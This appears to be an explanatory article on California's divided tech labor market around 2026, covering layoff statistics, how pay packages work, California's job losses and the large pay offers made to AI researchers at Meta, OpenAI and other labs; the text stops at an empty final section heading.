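# Silicon Valley's split job market of 2026: laid-off tech workers and highly paid AI specialists

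## How tech workers are paid, how layoffs are counted, and the job market of 2020 to 2024

In May 2026, the Los Angeles Times article *AI, layoffs and the worsening job market for California tech workers* reported that many laid-off tech workers in the state could not find jobs and were changing careers. Meanwhile, a tiny group of people with artificial intelligence (AI) skills was getting pay unprecedented in the industry.

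Both groups come from the same labor market. Its center is Silicon Valley, the string of towns near San Francisco Bay where Google, Meta, Apple and Nvidia have their headquarters, though these companies employ people across the country and abroad. Here, a "tech worker" is anyone who works for a technology company, in any role, or who does a technical job elsewhere. A recruiter at Google and a programmer at General Motors are both tech workers, though almost no statistics cover both. AI specialists, who are much rarer, are researchers or engineers who build or train AI models, as distinct from people who use AI tools at work.

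Much of what happened to laid-off tech workers began before AI tools could do much of their work. Companies hired quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic, started cutting jobs in 2022 as interest rates rose, cut far more in 2023, and then rehired slowly. News reports on these changes rely on pay figures and layoff totals that are easy to misread.

### What a pay package contains

A pay package is everything an employer promises to pay an employee over several years. It combines cash (a salary and usually a yearly bonus) with equity (company shares or rights to shares). Equity vests, meaning the employee earns it gradually, usually over about four years. An employee who leaves normally forfeits whatever has not vested.

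Suppose a large listed company hires an engineer on these terms (the figures are invented, but ordinary enough for a mid-level job in the Bay Area). The salary is $170,000 and the bonus 10 percent of that, or $17,000. The company also grants 2,000 restricted stock units, which are promises to hand over shares on set dates. The share price on the day is $100, so the grant is worth $200,000, and a quarter of it vests each year. The engineer's yearly pay is then:

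$170,000 + $17,000 + $50,000 = $237,000

The package comes to $948,000 over four years. A reporter could truthfully describe it as a job paying $237,000 a year or as a package of nearly $1 million, so a very large figure in a headline is hard to interpret without the number of years it covers.

The company fixed the number of shares, and their value moves with the market. If the price halves, the 500 shares that vest this year are worth $25,000 and the engineer's pay drops to $212,000. If it doubles, pay rises to $287,000. An engineer laid off after eighteen months loses unvested shares as well as a salary. With even vesting, the engineer keeps 750 shares and loses the other 1,250, worth $125,000 at the original price.

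Start-ups more often grant stock options. An option is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed on the day of the grant. If an employee has 10,000 options at $2 and the shares reach $10, the employee is $80,000 ahead before tax. If the shares are worth $1, the options are worth nothing. Shares in a private company have no open market, so the $80,000 is paper wealth, meaning the market value of shares or options that the holder has not sold and perhaps cannot sell yet. An employee who leaves often has only about 90 days to pay the $20,000 needed to buy the shares.

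Equity on this scale also matters to the state budget. In *California Economy and Taxes*, the Legislative Analyst's Office put the income tax that employers withhold on stock pay at more than $10 billion a year and attributed the growth to the AI boom in share prices. Stock pay makes tech hard to leave, too. In the Los Angeles Times' *Bay Area tech workers thought their jobs were safe*, Maria Jose Calero, a program manager who lost her job at the design-software company Autodesk in 2025, spoke of "golden handcuffs." She was considering work in healthcare and hospitality but doubted that it would cover her mortgage and her daughter's day care.

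### Four ways to count a layoff

The US government does not publish a separate count of tech layoffs, so journalists use four kinds of figures, each measuring something different.

The most quoted layoff count comes from Layoffs.fyi, a website that the San Francisco startup founder Roger Lee began as a pandemic project in March 2020. Lee logs layoffs that a company announces, the press reports, or someone otherwise verifies. He links to the source and leaves out rumors. Lee says his count is probably too low because many layoffs never become public. The database covers the whole world, which readers tend to miss. When the Los Angeles Times wrote in a story about California that more than 815,500 tech workers had lost their jobs since 2022, the number included people in Bangalore and Dublin. Even Bay Area companies make most of their cuts elsewhere. In *Where Are Most Tech Layoffs?*, Weinberg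 examined filings from 20 of these companies, including Uber, Lyft and Airbnb, apparently in 2020, and found that three-quarters of the employees they had laid off worked outside the region.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that companies hire to help the people they dismiss, publishes a monthly count of the job cuts that US-based employers announce. Its staff collect these from news reports, company filings, press releases and layoff notices. They also record the reason the employer gives, which no other well-known count does routinely. "Technology" in this series means businesses that mainly develop software or make computer hardware. Financial technology, electronics and telecommunications have separate categories. According to the firm's *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026), technology companies announced 133,988 cuts in 2024, and adding those three categories would bring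 the total to 156,740.

An announced cut is only a plan, though. CME Group, which runs futures exchanges and explains economic releases to traders, says that the plans can include eliminating unfilled positions and that some cuts never take place. It adds in *US: Challenger Job-Cut Report* that the series does not separate layoffs from attrition (not replacing people who leave) and misses jobs that a company cuts in small batches. In the state totals, Challenger assigns a cut to the place of the layoff or to the company's headquarters, depending on the announcement, so a cut counted in California may be a job in Texas.

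WARN notices are the warnings that the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act requires employers to give 60 days before a mass layoff or plant closing. The Act applies to employers with 100 or more full-time employees, according to *California Has Its Own Flavor of WARN Requirements* (National Law Review, 2022). It defines a mass layoff as one that affects 500 or more people at one site within 30 days, or 50 to 499 if they make up at least a third of the workforce there (Careerminds, *WARN Act California*). California's version covers employers with as few as 75 people and drops the one-third test.

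WARN notices are the most precise source on layoffs at a given place but the worst for a national total. They give the site, date and number of people laid off, but a company can keep its cuts below the threshold for filing, and each state publishes only its own notices. Block, the Oakland company that owns the payment firm Square, planned to cut 931 jobs in March 2025. Its California notice correctly listed 240, since it covered only that state.

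Official employment statistics come from two surveys. In one, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the states ask employers how many people they have on the payroll. In the other, interviewers ask households who has a job and who is looking for one, and the unemployment rate comes from the answers. The national rate was 4.1 percent in October 2026, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Payroll figures give the net result of all hiring and departures, so they don't change when a company dismisses 1,000 people and hires 1,000 others. They also sort workers by the employer's industry, so when General Motors lays off IT staff, the loss appears under the auto industry. The unemployment rate misses some lost tech jobs too, because a software engineer who retires early or takes a job as a security guard is not unemployed.

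Statisticians also revise these figures, sometimes enough to turn a reported gain into a loss. California's August 2025 payrolls at first showed a small gain. A month later, in *Nonfarm Jobs Decreased by 4,500*, the state's Employment Development Department lowered the August estimate by 14,100 jobs, to a loss of 10,300.

These sources therefore give different totals for the same year. For 2024, Layoffs.fyi counted 152,922 people laid off at 551 companies, according to NerdWallet's *Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs*, while Challenger counted 133,988. The currency firm RationalFX counted 280,991, more than double Challenger's total, by combining WARN notices, Layoffs.fyi, the job site TrueUp and the news site TechCrunch, as reported in Recruiting Headlines' *Latest Tech Layoff News*. Combining sources catches layoffs that any one of them misses, but it also risks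 counting the same layoff twice, since a WARN notice and a news story about one event rarely give the same number.

The counts can even move in opposite directions. From 2024 to 2025 the Layoffs.fyi total fell by a fifth, to 122,549, while Challenger's technology total rose by 15 percent, to 154,445, so a writer could cite a respectable source for either trend. Challenger's count for 2026 had already reached 178,450 by the end of November, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. Comparisons over time are safe only within one series, and even there the latest year's total tends to grow. Three days after 2022 ended, Morris (2023), in *There's only one time tech layoffs have ever happened faster*, gave the Layoffs.fyi total for that year as 153,160. By April 2024 it had risen to 164,969.

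### The boom and the cuts

| Year | Tech layoffs worldwide (Layoffs.fyi) | Companies with layoffs (Layoffs.fyi) | Announced job cuts, all US industries (Challenger) | Announced hiring plans, all US industries (Challenger) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 80,000 (from March) | n/a | 2,304,755 | 3,190,862 |
| 2021 | about 15,000 | n/a | 321,970 | 1,752,417 |
| 2022 | 164,969 | 1,061 | 363,824 | 1,482,364 |
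| 2023 | 262,682 | 1,186 | 721,677 | 780,123 |
| 2024 | 152,922 | 551 | 761,358 | 769,953 |

The Layoffs.fyi figures for 2020 and 2021 come from Techzine's *Tech layoffs surged more in 2022*, and those for 2022 and 2023 from IEEE ComSoc's *184K global tech layoffs in 2025 to date*. The hiring column is only a rough guide to tech, because most announced hiring plans are for seasonal jobs in shops and warehouses.

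Tech companies, like employers everywhere else, laid people off at the start of the pandemic. Then people who could not go out moved their shopping, meetings and social lives online, and the companies that served them hired as though the change were permanent. Tech layoffs almost stopped in 2021. At the height of the boom in 2022, the US tech sector was adding jobs at a rate of 300,000 a year, twice its usual pace before the pandemic, according to *California Keeps Losing Tech Jobs*, an October 2025 article in Apricitas, a newsletter by the economics writer Joseph Politano.

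Borrowing was cheap until March 2022, when the Federal Reserve began raising its interest rate from near zero. The rate was above 5 percent by the middle of 2023. Higher rates hurt tech companies more than most because so much of their value depends on profits they hope to make years from now. A dollar due in ten years is worth 82 cents today at 2 percent interest, but 61 cents at 5 percent. Start-ups that lose money every month are affected immediately because they depend on funding from investors, who now value them less.

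The timing of the layoffs fits the rise in interest rates. According to fDi Intelligence, a publication on cross-border investment, the layoffs of early 2022 clustered in smaller start-ups in fields that rising rates hit hardest, such as finance, real estate, food and transportation, while venture capital funding fell sharply. Large companies followed from November. The Information, in a later article apparently from autumn 2023, blamed their troubles on a downturn in advertising and in corporate spending on software.

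Meta, which owns Facebook, dismissed 11,000 people that November, about 13 percent of its staff, and Twitter let go about half of its 7,500 employees after Elon Musk bought it. Amazon announced about 18,000 cuts in January 2023, according to an Associated Press (2023) list carried by Fortune (2023). The list also includes 12,000 cuts at Google, 10,000 at Microsoft and about 8,000 at Salesforce, which sells business software. The five companies other than Twitter account for about 59,000, or 40 percent, of the 147,000 tech layoffs between October 2022 and January 2023 (fDi Intelligence says "nearly half"). Challenger counted 102,391 technology job cuts in the first quarter of 2023.

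Much of the cutting seems to have reversed the boom's hiring. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, laid off more than 1,000 people in 2022 and said it would still have a larger staff than a year earlier. Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, said companies that had "hired to the moon" were falling back to Earth. *AI a job killer?* (Los Angeles Times, March 2024) attributed most of the layoffs to stricter investors and a stock market that rewarded companies for cutting. That would help explain why very profitable firms also cut jobs, which over-hiring alone does not fully account for.

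Employers rarely gave AI as a reason for job cuts at the time. Challenger began tracking it as a reason in 2023 and had attributed 71,825 cuts to it by the end of 2025, including 54,836 in 2025. That leaves about 17,000 for 2023 and 2024 together, a little over 1 percent of the nearly 1.5 million cuts announced in all industries in those two years. Employers may have had AI in mind without mentioning it, and some were already moving money toward AI projects. But AI is unlikely to have had a large hidden effect on the cuts of 2022, because OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until November 30 of that year.

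A tax change is a more plausible contributing cause, and many founders and accountants have pointed to it. Through 2021, American companies could deduct the whole cost of their research in the year they spent the money. Starting with the 2022 tax year, the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017 required them to spread the deduction over five years for research done in the United States and fifteen for research abroad. The act also classed all software development as research, so the rule applied to programmers' salaries.

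A young company that spent its entire $1 million in revenue on American programmers would have had no profit and owed no tax under the old rule. Under the new rule, it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year (a fifth of the cost, halved because the law treated the spending as starting in mid-year). That left a taxable profit of $900,000, and at the corporate rate of 21 percent it owed $189,000, which it did not have. The extra tax shrank each year as deductions from earlier spending accumulated, and at constant spending it was gone by the sixth year.

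The tax rule could push a small software company with revenue but no profit into layoffs. It doesn't explain the cuts well at Meta or Google, which had the cash to pay the tax, or at start-ups whose losses were so large that they owed nothing with or without the rule. Companies had to spread deductions for foreign research over fifteen years, which, if anything, gave them a reason to keep programmers in the United States. In July 2025 Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research, starting with the 2025 tax year, but kept the fifteen-year rule for foreign research. Announced tech job cuts still rose in 2026. This is weak evidence because so much else was going on, but if the tax rule had been the main thing holding back hiring, there should have been some visible improvement by then.

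In the Layoffs.fyi data, the average layoff was about 155 people per company in 2022, 221 in 2023 and 278 in 2024. By 2024, far fewer companies were cutting jobs, and those companies were bigger. Small layoffs may also have stopped making the news. The Information reported in 2023 that the reasons for layoffs were becoming more specific to each business. The chipmaker Qualcomm, for example, was cutting 1,258 jobs in California during a slump in mobile phones.

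Hiring did not recover. Fortune (2024) described an industry that had once absorbed new graduates and was now far more selective. By Challenger's count, technology companies announced plans in 2024 to hire 16,207 people in the United States and to cut 133,988 jobs. The gap overstates the weakness in hiring, because companies publicize layoffs far more often than ordinary recruitment. Payroll figures show a smaller loss. In the autumn of 2025 the US tech sector had about 90,000 fewer jobs than at its peak in 2023, although Layoffs.fyi had logged some 415,000 layoffs in 2023 and 2024 alone. Part of the difference is layoffs outside the country, and much of the rest must be unannounced hiring. Even a small net loss was bad for people out of work, because a sector that normally added 150,000 jobs a year had stopped growing. Politano calls the decline the longest and largest sustained fall in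 tech employment since the dot-com bust of the early 2000s.

### Why California lost more than other states

The United States had about 570,000 more tech jobs in April 2024 than in January 2020, while California had about 6,000 more, according to an earlier article by Politano summarized by ITIF (2024), a technology-policy think tank in Washington. By the middle of 2025 California had fewer tech jobs than at the start of 2020, having gained 60,000 by the middle of 2022 and lost 71,000 over the next three years. Its share of US tech jobs fell from nearly 19 percent before the pandemic to nearly 16 percent by the autumn of 2025.

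Politano found that tech employment in California still rises and falls at about the same time as in the rest of the country. But it has grown 3 to 4 percent a year slower in California than elsewhere since 2021, after growing 3 to 4 percent a year faster through 2019. Florida, Texas and Washington appear to have gained the most, though detailed data exist for only some states. Politano attributes the reversal mainly to the cost of housing and energy in California, which is among the highest in the nation. The state builds too little of either to make room for newcomers.

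Remote work probably helps explain California's losses. High costs can't explain them alone, because the state was already expensive in 2019, when it was pulling ahead. Once engineers could keep Bay Area jobs while living in Austin or Miami, and employers could hire there, high rents became a reason to leave. Politano names telework as a major driver of departures from the state and notes that it has since leveled off or declined. The losses also slowed, which is consistent with this explanation.

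Gad Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market think tank, argues instead that California may be losing white-collar jobs because it is furthest along in adopting AI, which would make it an early case of what will happen everywhere. *Is California a Harbinger of the AI Job Disruption?* (2026), a Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives, is sympathetic to the idea but points out that the decline in white-collar jobs started before ChatGPT came out, and that companies could hardly have reorganized around AI in its first few months. California's share of tech jobs had been slipping since 2020. AI did not start the losses, though it may well have added to them later.

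The size of the loss depends on how tech is defined. The same Bloomberg column uses federal payroll data for six industries and finds that California lost 107,900 jobs in them, or 11 percent, between August 2022 and early 2026. The Public Policy Institute of California, which the Los Angeles Times cited in May 2026, reports a 17 percent drop from mid-2022 to February 2026, but for "information" jobs, a category that includes Hollywood. One of the column's six industries, computer systems design, consists mostly of firms like Accenture and Infosys that help other businesses use software. Jobs at these firms have spread across the country along with the firms' customers. Without those jobs, California's share of tech employment still looks respectable by historical standards, though well below its 2020 level.

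Tech layoffs also hurt workers in other industries. Enrico Moretti, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, told KQED in *Tech Layoffs and Higher Than Average Unemployment* that tech employed at most 20 to 25 percent of Bay Area workers at its peak. He said its larger effect came from its employees' spending, which created jobs in shops, restaurants and construction. When tech shrinks, that spending falls and some of those jobs disappear. When the program aired in late 2025, California's unemployment rate was 5.5 percent, the highest of any state.

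The tech jobs that stayed in California were the well-paid ones. Californians still received nearly a third of all US tech wages and benefits in 2025. In the information sector, the state's share of pay had risen slightly above its pre-pandemic level, even though its share of jobs had fallen sharply. California companies took in an even larger share of US venture capital, 85 percent, or about $228 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. More than half of that went to OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies that train the most capable AI models.

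## How pay for a few AI researchers reached nine figures from 2025

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable AI models. In 2025 they began bidding for each other's researchers, offering more than the industry had paid before. One researcher's offer averaged $62.5 million a year. AI researchers were already well paid. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the London lab's staff cost about $345,000 each, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, an article from the online-teaching company DeepLearning.AI. Around 2023, after ChatGPT came out, packages for top-level software engineers passed $700,000.

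### Meta's offers in the summer of 2025

Meta started the bidding. Its Llama models had fallen behind those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and in mid-2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set up Meta Superintelligence Labs to build AI that surpasses human abilities. Zuckerberg recruited researchers in person, meeting candidates at his homes in Palo Alto and Lake Tahoe, according to Axios' *Zuck's AI moonshot*. He also visited candidates at their homes, sometimes bringing homemade soup. Gurman and Wagner (2025) reported that four OpenAI researchers, Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren, agreed to join on the same day in June. Meta soon had at least 16 new scientists and engineers from other companies, ten of them from OpenAI, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*.

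Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the sums public in June 2025, when he said on a podcast that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million and more than that in yearly pay. Taken literally, this would come to more than $500 million over four years. Wired reported smaller offers of up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year.

Meta disputed both versions. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was "just being dishonest," according to 9to5Mac's *Meta offered Apple's head of foundation models more than $200M*. Bosworth said the $100 million was total pay and that only a few leadership roles paid that much. A spokesman, Andy Stone, called the reports of $300 million packages false and said Meta's pay had been "misrepresented all over the place."

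Meta did not deny that it had offered some people $100 million. The remaining dispute was about how many people got such offers, how many years the money covered, and how much of it was cash up front. Everyone who spoke had a reason to slant their account. Altman was trying to keep his staff, and Bosworth was talking to thousands of Meta engineers who had not received such an offer.

Matt Deitke, one of the researchers named in reports of the offers, was 24 and had dropped out of the University of Washington. At the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a Seattle lab, he had started Molmo, a chatbot that works with images as well as text, according to Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025). He had since helped found a start-up, and Zuckerberg phoned him directly, according to a New York Times story republished as The Star's *AI researchers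 are negotiating US$250mil pay packages. Just like NBA stars* (2025). Ruoming Pang ran the team that built Apple's AI models. Andrew Tulloch had worked at Meta for 11 years, left for OpenAI in 2023, and then co-founded the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026).

| Recruit | Reported offer | Result | Status of the figure |
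|---|---|---|---|
| Matt Deitke | $125 million over four years, then $250 million, with up to $100 million of it in the first year | Turned down the first offer, accepted the second | New York Times report |
| Ruoming Pang | More than $200 million over several years | Accepted | Bloomberg report from unnamed sources; Meta confirmed the hire |
| Andrew Tulloch | Up to $1.5 billion, if he earned the top bonuses and the shares did extremely well | Refused, then joined a few months later | Wall Street Journal report; his eventual pay is undisclosed |
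| Unnamed leaders | Up to $300 million over four years | Unknown | Wired report, which Meta called false |

Newser's *Bidding Wars for AI's Top Talent Would Make an NBA Star Blush* describes Deitke's decision, and Entrepreneur's *Meta Is Reportedly Paying an Apple Engineer Over $200 Million* includes Meta's confirmation that it hired Pang. The $1.5 billion figure is quoted more than any other from this episode, but it is the least useful because it was the most Tulloch could have earned from an offer he refused.

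### What is inside a $200 million package

Pang's package is the easiest of these to break down. Bloomberg's sources said that recruits to the new labs got a salary, a signing bonus and Meta shares, with the shares worth the most. The signing bonus could be larger for people who gave up valuable start-up equity, so part of the headline figure may only replace what they lost. Much of the money depended on performance targets and years of service, according to TipRanks' summary of the same report. Some grants took longer than the usual four years to vest.

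The exact split is not public, but an invented example shows how much the conditions matter. Suppose that $200 million over four years consists of a $20 million signing bonus, a salary of $1 million a year, and $176 million in shares, valued at the grant-day price, that vest in equal parts every quarter.

| What happens | Signing bonus | Salary | Shares | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays four years, share price unchanged, all targets met | $20m | $4m | $176m | $200m |
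| Stays four years, share price falls 40 percent at the start and stays there | $20m | $4m | $105.6m | $129.6m |
| The same fall, and half the shares depended on a target the recruit missed | $20m | $4m | $52.8m | $76.8m |
| Leaves after seven months, with two quarters' shares vested | $20m | $0.6m | $22m | $42.6m |
| Leaves after seven months, under a contract where nothing vests in the first year and leavers repay the bonus | $0 | $0.6m | $0 | $0.6m |

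Pang left Meta after about seven months. OpenAI had been pursuing him for several of those months, according to Reuters' *OpenAI hires Meta AI researcher who previously led Apple's models team*. It is unknown how much of his Meta pay he kept or whether OpenAI made up for what he lost, so the 2025 headlines don't establish that he became $200 million richer.

### The employers' argument

Employers and recruiters usually justify offering one employee this much by arguing that very few people have run AI training at the largest scale, and that one such person can save or waste huge sums on computing. They also argue that a rival who hires the person gets what the person has learned.

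In 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a Chinese report on the competition for AI talent among ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and others, researchers speak of a model's "recipe," which covers the size of the model, the mixture of data, the order of training, and many small tricks that nobody writes down. People learn it through failed experiments. One full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan, sometimes over 100 million (about $15 million), so a mistake can cost more than several researchers' salaries.

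Few people get to practice work that expensive. A headhunter quoted in the report estimated that 200 people in China can lead large-scale pre-training, the first and usually the most expensive stage of building a model. When one of them changes jobs, their knowledge of how to train a model goes to the new employer. Zhou Chang, who had worked on image and video models at Alibaba, joined ByteDance in 2024 for a package above 10 million yuan. According to the report, his arrival brought rapid progress that led to Seedance, ByteDance's successful video model.

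OpenAI's accounts give a budget to test the arithmetic on. Audited documents obtained by the technology writer Ed Zitron and described by Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, show $19.18 billion of research and development in 2025, up from $7.81 billion in 2024. The Financial Times reported about the same figure for 2025, as Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, relates. Of this, $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, and Zitron thinks it most likely paid for training. Take that as the training budget. Then:

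1 percent of $10.59 billion = about $106 million a year

Deitke's package averages $62.5 million a year. A lab with OpenAI's budget would recover that if he made training 0.6 percent more efficient. In practice, the lab would probably spend the savings on training a better model, but the value would be similar. At a start-up with a training budget of $100 million, the same gain would be worth $600,000. The enormous growth in training budgets, more than any sudden improvement in researchers' abilities, probably explains much of why pay rose so high in 2025.

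But this calculation leaves out what the lab would gain by hiring someone else. Suppose Deitke would improve efficiency by 3 percent, worth $318 million a year, and another good researcher, available for $2 million, would improve it by 2.5 percent, worth $265 million. Hiring Deitke would gain the lab an extra $53 million but cost an extra $60.5 million, so it should hire the other researcher. If the other researcher would manage only 1 percent, Deitke would gain the lab an extra $212 million, well above his extra cost. The right choice depends on the difference between the two researchers, which no lab can measure before hiring either of them.

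### Superstar economics

The standard theory of such pay comes from *The Economics of Superstars*, a 1981 paper by the American economist Sherwin Rosen. Rosen gave two reasons why a few performers earn so much more than others who are nearly as good. First, lesser talent is a poor substitute for greater talent, since hearing several mediocre singers does not add up to hearing one excellent one. Second, a single performance can serve a very large market at little extra cost, for example through a recording.

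Together these make pay rise faster than talent. A performer's revenue is price times the number of tickets or records sold, and both rise with quality. If a singer who is 5 percent better can charge 5 percent more and attract 60 percent more listeners, that singer earns 68 percent more revenue (1.05 × 1.6 = 1.68). When recording or broadcasting enlarges the market, most of the gain goes to the people at the top, even if their talent has not changed.

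An AI model resembles a recording in that a lab trains it once and then sells it to every customer, so a small improvement in the training method improves every copy. The comparison is weaker for labs hiring researchers. Rosen's audiences know how good a singer is, but a lab has to infer a researcher's ability from work that many people did together. There are also only a handful of labs hiring. If there were just one rich lab, a researcher could ask for little more than the next-best job paid. When several labs want the same person, each has to beat the others' offers, so the researcher gets a much larger share of the value the labs expect from the hire.

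宁明亮 (2026) argues in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, a Chinese business commentary, that labs also bid according to what they would lose if a competitor got the person. On this view, labs pay a premium for whatever skill is scarcest, and the premium disappears when the scarcity shifts to another skill. 宁明亮 adds that pay depends on how much cash the buyers have. The four largest cloud companies planned more than $700 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, mostly on data centers and chips, and Amazon's was about to exceed the cash its business generated.

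Recruiters often point out that even nine-figure pay is small beside such budgets. Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that Meta's offers were real and called them cheap compared with the value a company creates. That may be right, but the small share of the budget shows only that a company can afford the pay, not that the pay is worthwhile.

### How the argument held up

Scarcity is the best supported of the three premises, though it is less permanent than the pay suggests. Wei Xiaokang, who formerly led recruiting at ByteDance and Meituan, still thinks 100 million yuan a year is not expensive for the best people, because training budgets run to tens of billions. But he says in 凤凰网's *前字节、美团招聘负责人：给顶尖大模型人才开1亿元年薪"不贵* (2026) that the top 100 or so specialists in China's large general-purpose models were already in oversupply by late 2026. Fewer Chinese companies were still competing,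 and some graduates with papers at leading conferences and internships at leading labs could not get an interview. Wei thinks only people who open new directions will always be scarce. America had more money, so its market may differ.

Deitke doesn't fit the premise well. His best-known model came from a research institute with far less computing power than Meta, so Meta can hardly have been paying for experience with the largest training runs. It was more likely paying for his potential, which is harder to price.

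There is less evidence that individual researchers make the difference. Large teams build frontier models, and a lab can't observe how a model would have turned out without one particular member. A former head of North American recruiting at Google DeepMind told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that a famous researcher attracts others, like a star quarterback. This gives employers a reason to pay for a researcher's reputation as well as their work. She also warned against collecting "a trophy case of researchers," because a talented team still needs cohesion.

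From April 2026, Meta's new labs released the Muse family of models, and its models were competitive again. Besides hiring highly paid researchers, Meta had bought vast amounts of computing power as part of a three-year plan to spend more than $600 billion in the United States, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026). The recovery is encouraging for the hiring strategy, but either the researchers or the computing power could have produced it.

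Many of Meta's highly paid hires did not stay long. Ethan Knight left the small core team within weeks, as a Meta spokesman confirmed in The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025). The same article cites a Financial Times report that Zhao had threatened to return to OpenAI. Jiahui Yu, one of the four who signed together, left after 14 months to start a company, according to 智东西's *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026). Tulloch, whom Meta first courted in summer 2025, resigned in September 2026 after about a year at the company. He had delayed leaving until Meta launched its new models and assistant, according to Albergotti's *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (2026).

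Meta, which set off the industry's most expensive hiring spree, gained 778 research scientists and lost 785 over one year, a net loss of seven. 宁明亮 cites these figures from the data provider People in AI. Few of these scientists can have had nine-figure packages, and the departures may include people Meta dismissed.

In the same data, the median researcher at Anthropic had been there for only 0.8 years, mostly because the company's research staff grew by about 150 percent in the year. If a team grows from 100 people to 250 in a year, at least 150 of them, or 60 percent, arrived within that year, so the median is below one year even if nobody leaves.

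Meta may have got what it paid for even from researchers who soon left. If it wanted their methods, it may have learned most of them within months, and those who left early gave up their unvested shares. But they then took the methods to their next employer, and some candidates reportedly reveal their team's methods in job interviews. A lab that pays for a lead over its rivals may therefore keep it only briefly. The evidence suggests that labs were bidding for current knowledge more than for a small group of people whose work is worth $60 million every year.

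### What OpenAI and other employers paid by late 2026

Altman answered Meta's offers by telling his researchers that "missionaries will beat mercenaries." OpenAI also raised their pay. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that executives were "recalibrating" compensation, and in August 2025 the company gave one-time bonuses to selected researchers and engineers. Some retention bonuses reached $1.5 million. OpenAI later abolished the waiting period before a new employee's first shares vest. This period is usually a year, though Particle.news' *OpenAI Sets Record With $1.5 Million Average Stock Grants Per Employee* reports that OpenAI's was six months at the time. New recruits could now leave after a few months and keep some shares, which made joining less risky.

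OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million for each of about 4,000 employees in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). After adjusting for inflation, that is about six times the average at Google before it went public in 2004. The implied total of $6 billion is consistent with the Journal's estimate that stock pay was 46 percent of OpenAI's revenue, which was $13.07 billion.

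The average is a poor guide to what a typical employee receives. If 100 people received $20 million each, they would take $2 billion of the $6 billion, and the other 3,900 would average just over $1 million. The figure also covers everyone on the payroll, including lawyers and recruiters. Stock-based pay is also only paper wealth until employees sell their shares. In August 2026 OpenAI completed a $7 billion purchase of shares from its staff, which turned some of that wealth into cash, at a company valuation of $852 billion, according to Сарычева's Russian business report, *OpenAI выкупила акции сотрудников на $7 млрд*. A stock market listing would let staff cash in far more, but Altman said in September that there would be none in 2026.

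Filed accounts for OpenAI's British subsidiary offer a rare check on this reporting. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, found total staff costs of £258 million for an average of 110 people. Wages and salaries averaged about £794,000 per person, and share awards about £1.5 million. The subsidiary does sales and marketing as well as research, so pay at this level extends beyond a few famous scientists. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, put Anthropic's staff costs at more than $100,000 per person per month, excluding any gains on shares employees already held when the company moved toward a stock market listing.

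Ordinary researchers elsewhere earn less. Tim Tully, a partner at the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, estimated stock grants of $2 million to $4 million for research scientists at start-ups on their fourth large round of funding. Over a four-year vesting period, that is $500,000 to $1 million a year on top of salary. Salaries at OpenAI start above $200,000 for many roles. In November 2026 the investor Jason Calacanis said on a podcast that a new computer science graduate had been offered $40 million in equity over four years. 新智元's *Anthropic开出2.7亿天价疯抢CS本科生！OpenAI迎史上最惨一周* (2026) repeated the story, but no employer has confirmed it, so it is only a rumour for now.

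Other start-up employees did not share in the increase. In *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, Walker cites data from Carta, a company that manages start-ups' share records, showing that pay for AI and machine learning engineers had risen more than 30 percent in 12 months. The average start-up employee hired in 2025, however, got half as many shares as one hired in 2022, a drop that does not simply reflect lower valuations because it is measured in shares.

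### Buying a start-up for its people

Some of the largest payments are made through deals between companies rather than as salaries. In a "reverse acquihire," a large company hires a start-up's leaders and best engineers without buying the start-up, often while paying its investors for a license or a stake. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, came to run Meta's new labs. Meta also agreed to acquire NFDG, the venture capital firm of Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman, before hiring both men.

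The $14.3 billion bought nearly half of a functioning business and went to the business or its shareholders, not to Wang as pay. But such deals help explain the individual packages. Deitke and Tulloch had both helped found start-ups. A founder weighing a job at Meta compares it with owning part of a company that investors may soon value in the billions, so the offer has to be set partly as if Meta were buying a company. Founding a company also still appealed to people with top jobs in the industry. In August 2026 Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three senior researchers to start one.

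For a start-up's other employees, these deals can be worse than a normal acquisition. A buyer of the whole company has to pay for its shares, including those that staff hold through options. If the buyer hires only the leaders, everyone else may be left with options in a company whose value depended mainly on the people who left.

### The pull on universities

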